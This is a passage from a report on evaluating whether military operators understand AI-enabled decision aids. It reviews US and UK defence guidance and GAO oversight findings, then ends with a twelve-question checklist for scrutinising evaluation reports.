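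This advice is good and covers most of what an evaluator needs. But the recommended actions have no pass marks, and the framework reports finding no ready-made measure for the effect of explanations. The guidebook leaves generative AI to a later release. It also doesn't set requirements. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that instructions and manuals state the requirements and guidebooks add detail.

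The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also called JSP 936. Understanding is one of its five principles, according to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, a summary in a database of AI policy. The second part of JSP 936 is a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of a related tool, states that the toolkit is not public, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a threshold.

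No public American or British text described here sets a passing score for operators. A universal score would make little sense, since missing an error in a fuel estimate has very different consequences from missing one in a target nomination. But a rule could require each programme to set its own passing score before testing and publish it with the results, at least inside the government.

The existing rules may not be enforced. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined responsible AI at the Pentagon in *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. Its Chief Digital and AI Officer issues guidance, and the armed services and agencies carry it out. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible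 use had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledged projects don't always follow the guidelines closely.

The operational test office has also lost staff, and GAO warned that the office will struggle to oversee weapon testing effectively if the shortage continues. The January strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove and gives a board the power to waive requirements that aren't in statute. A programme could in principle obtain a waiver from the manual's requirements, so readers may want to check whether it did. The department also planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026, according to GAO, so there may be newer versions to check.

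### Checking someone else's report

A reader with an evaluation report and half an hour can learn most of what matters from these questions:

1. **What did the operators do?** If they only rated their own understanding, the report doesn't measure understanding.
2. **Who were they?** Look for people who hold the job and have had the normal training. Check that language models didn't stand in for them.
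3. **Where did the right answers come from?** They shouldn't come from the system's own rationale.
4. **How many wrong recommendations did they see, and of how many kinds?** Two errors of one kind can't support a general claim.
5. **Does the report separate right recommendations from wrong ones?** A single accuracy figure can make a rubber stamp look excellent.
6. **How many sound recommendations did they reject?** Without this figure, a high catch rate may only reflect suspicion.
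7. **What was the comparison?** A claim that explanations helped needs a group without them, and preferably one with placeholders.
8. **Who set the pass mark, and when?** Look for a date before the test and a reason based on costs or a baseline.
9. **How many individuals failed?** Ask for the lowest scores as well as the average.
10. **Which version did they use, and what has changed since?** Include the data feeds, the mission and the staff.
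11. **What did the evaluators leave out?** Dropped cases, unfinished sessions and excluded operators can all raise a score.
12. **Does the conclusion match the task?** "Operators caught 27 of 30 planted errors" is a result. "Operators understand the system" needs evidence from predictions or probes as well.
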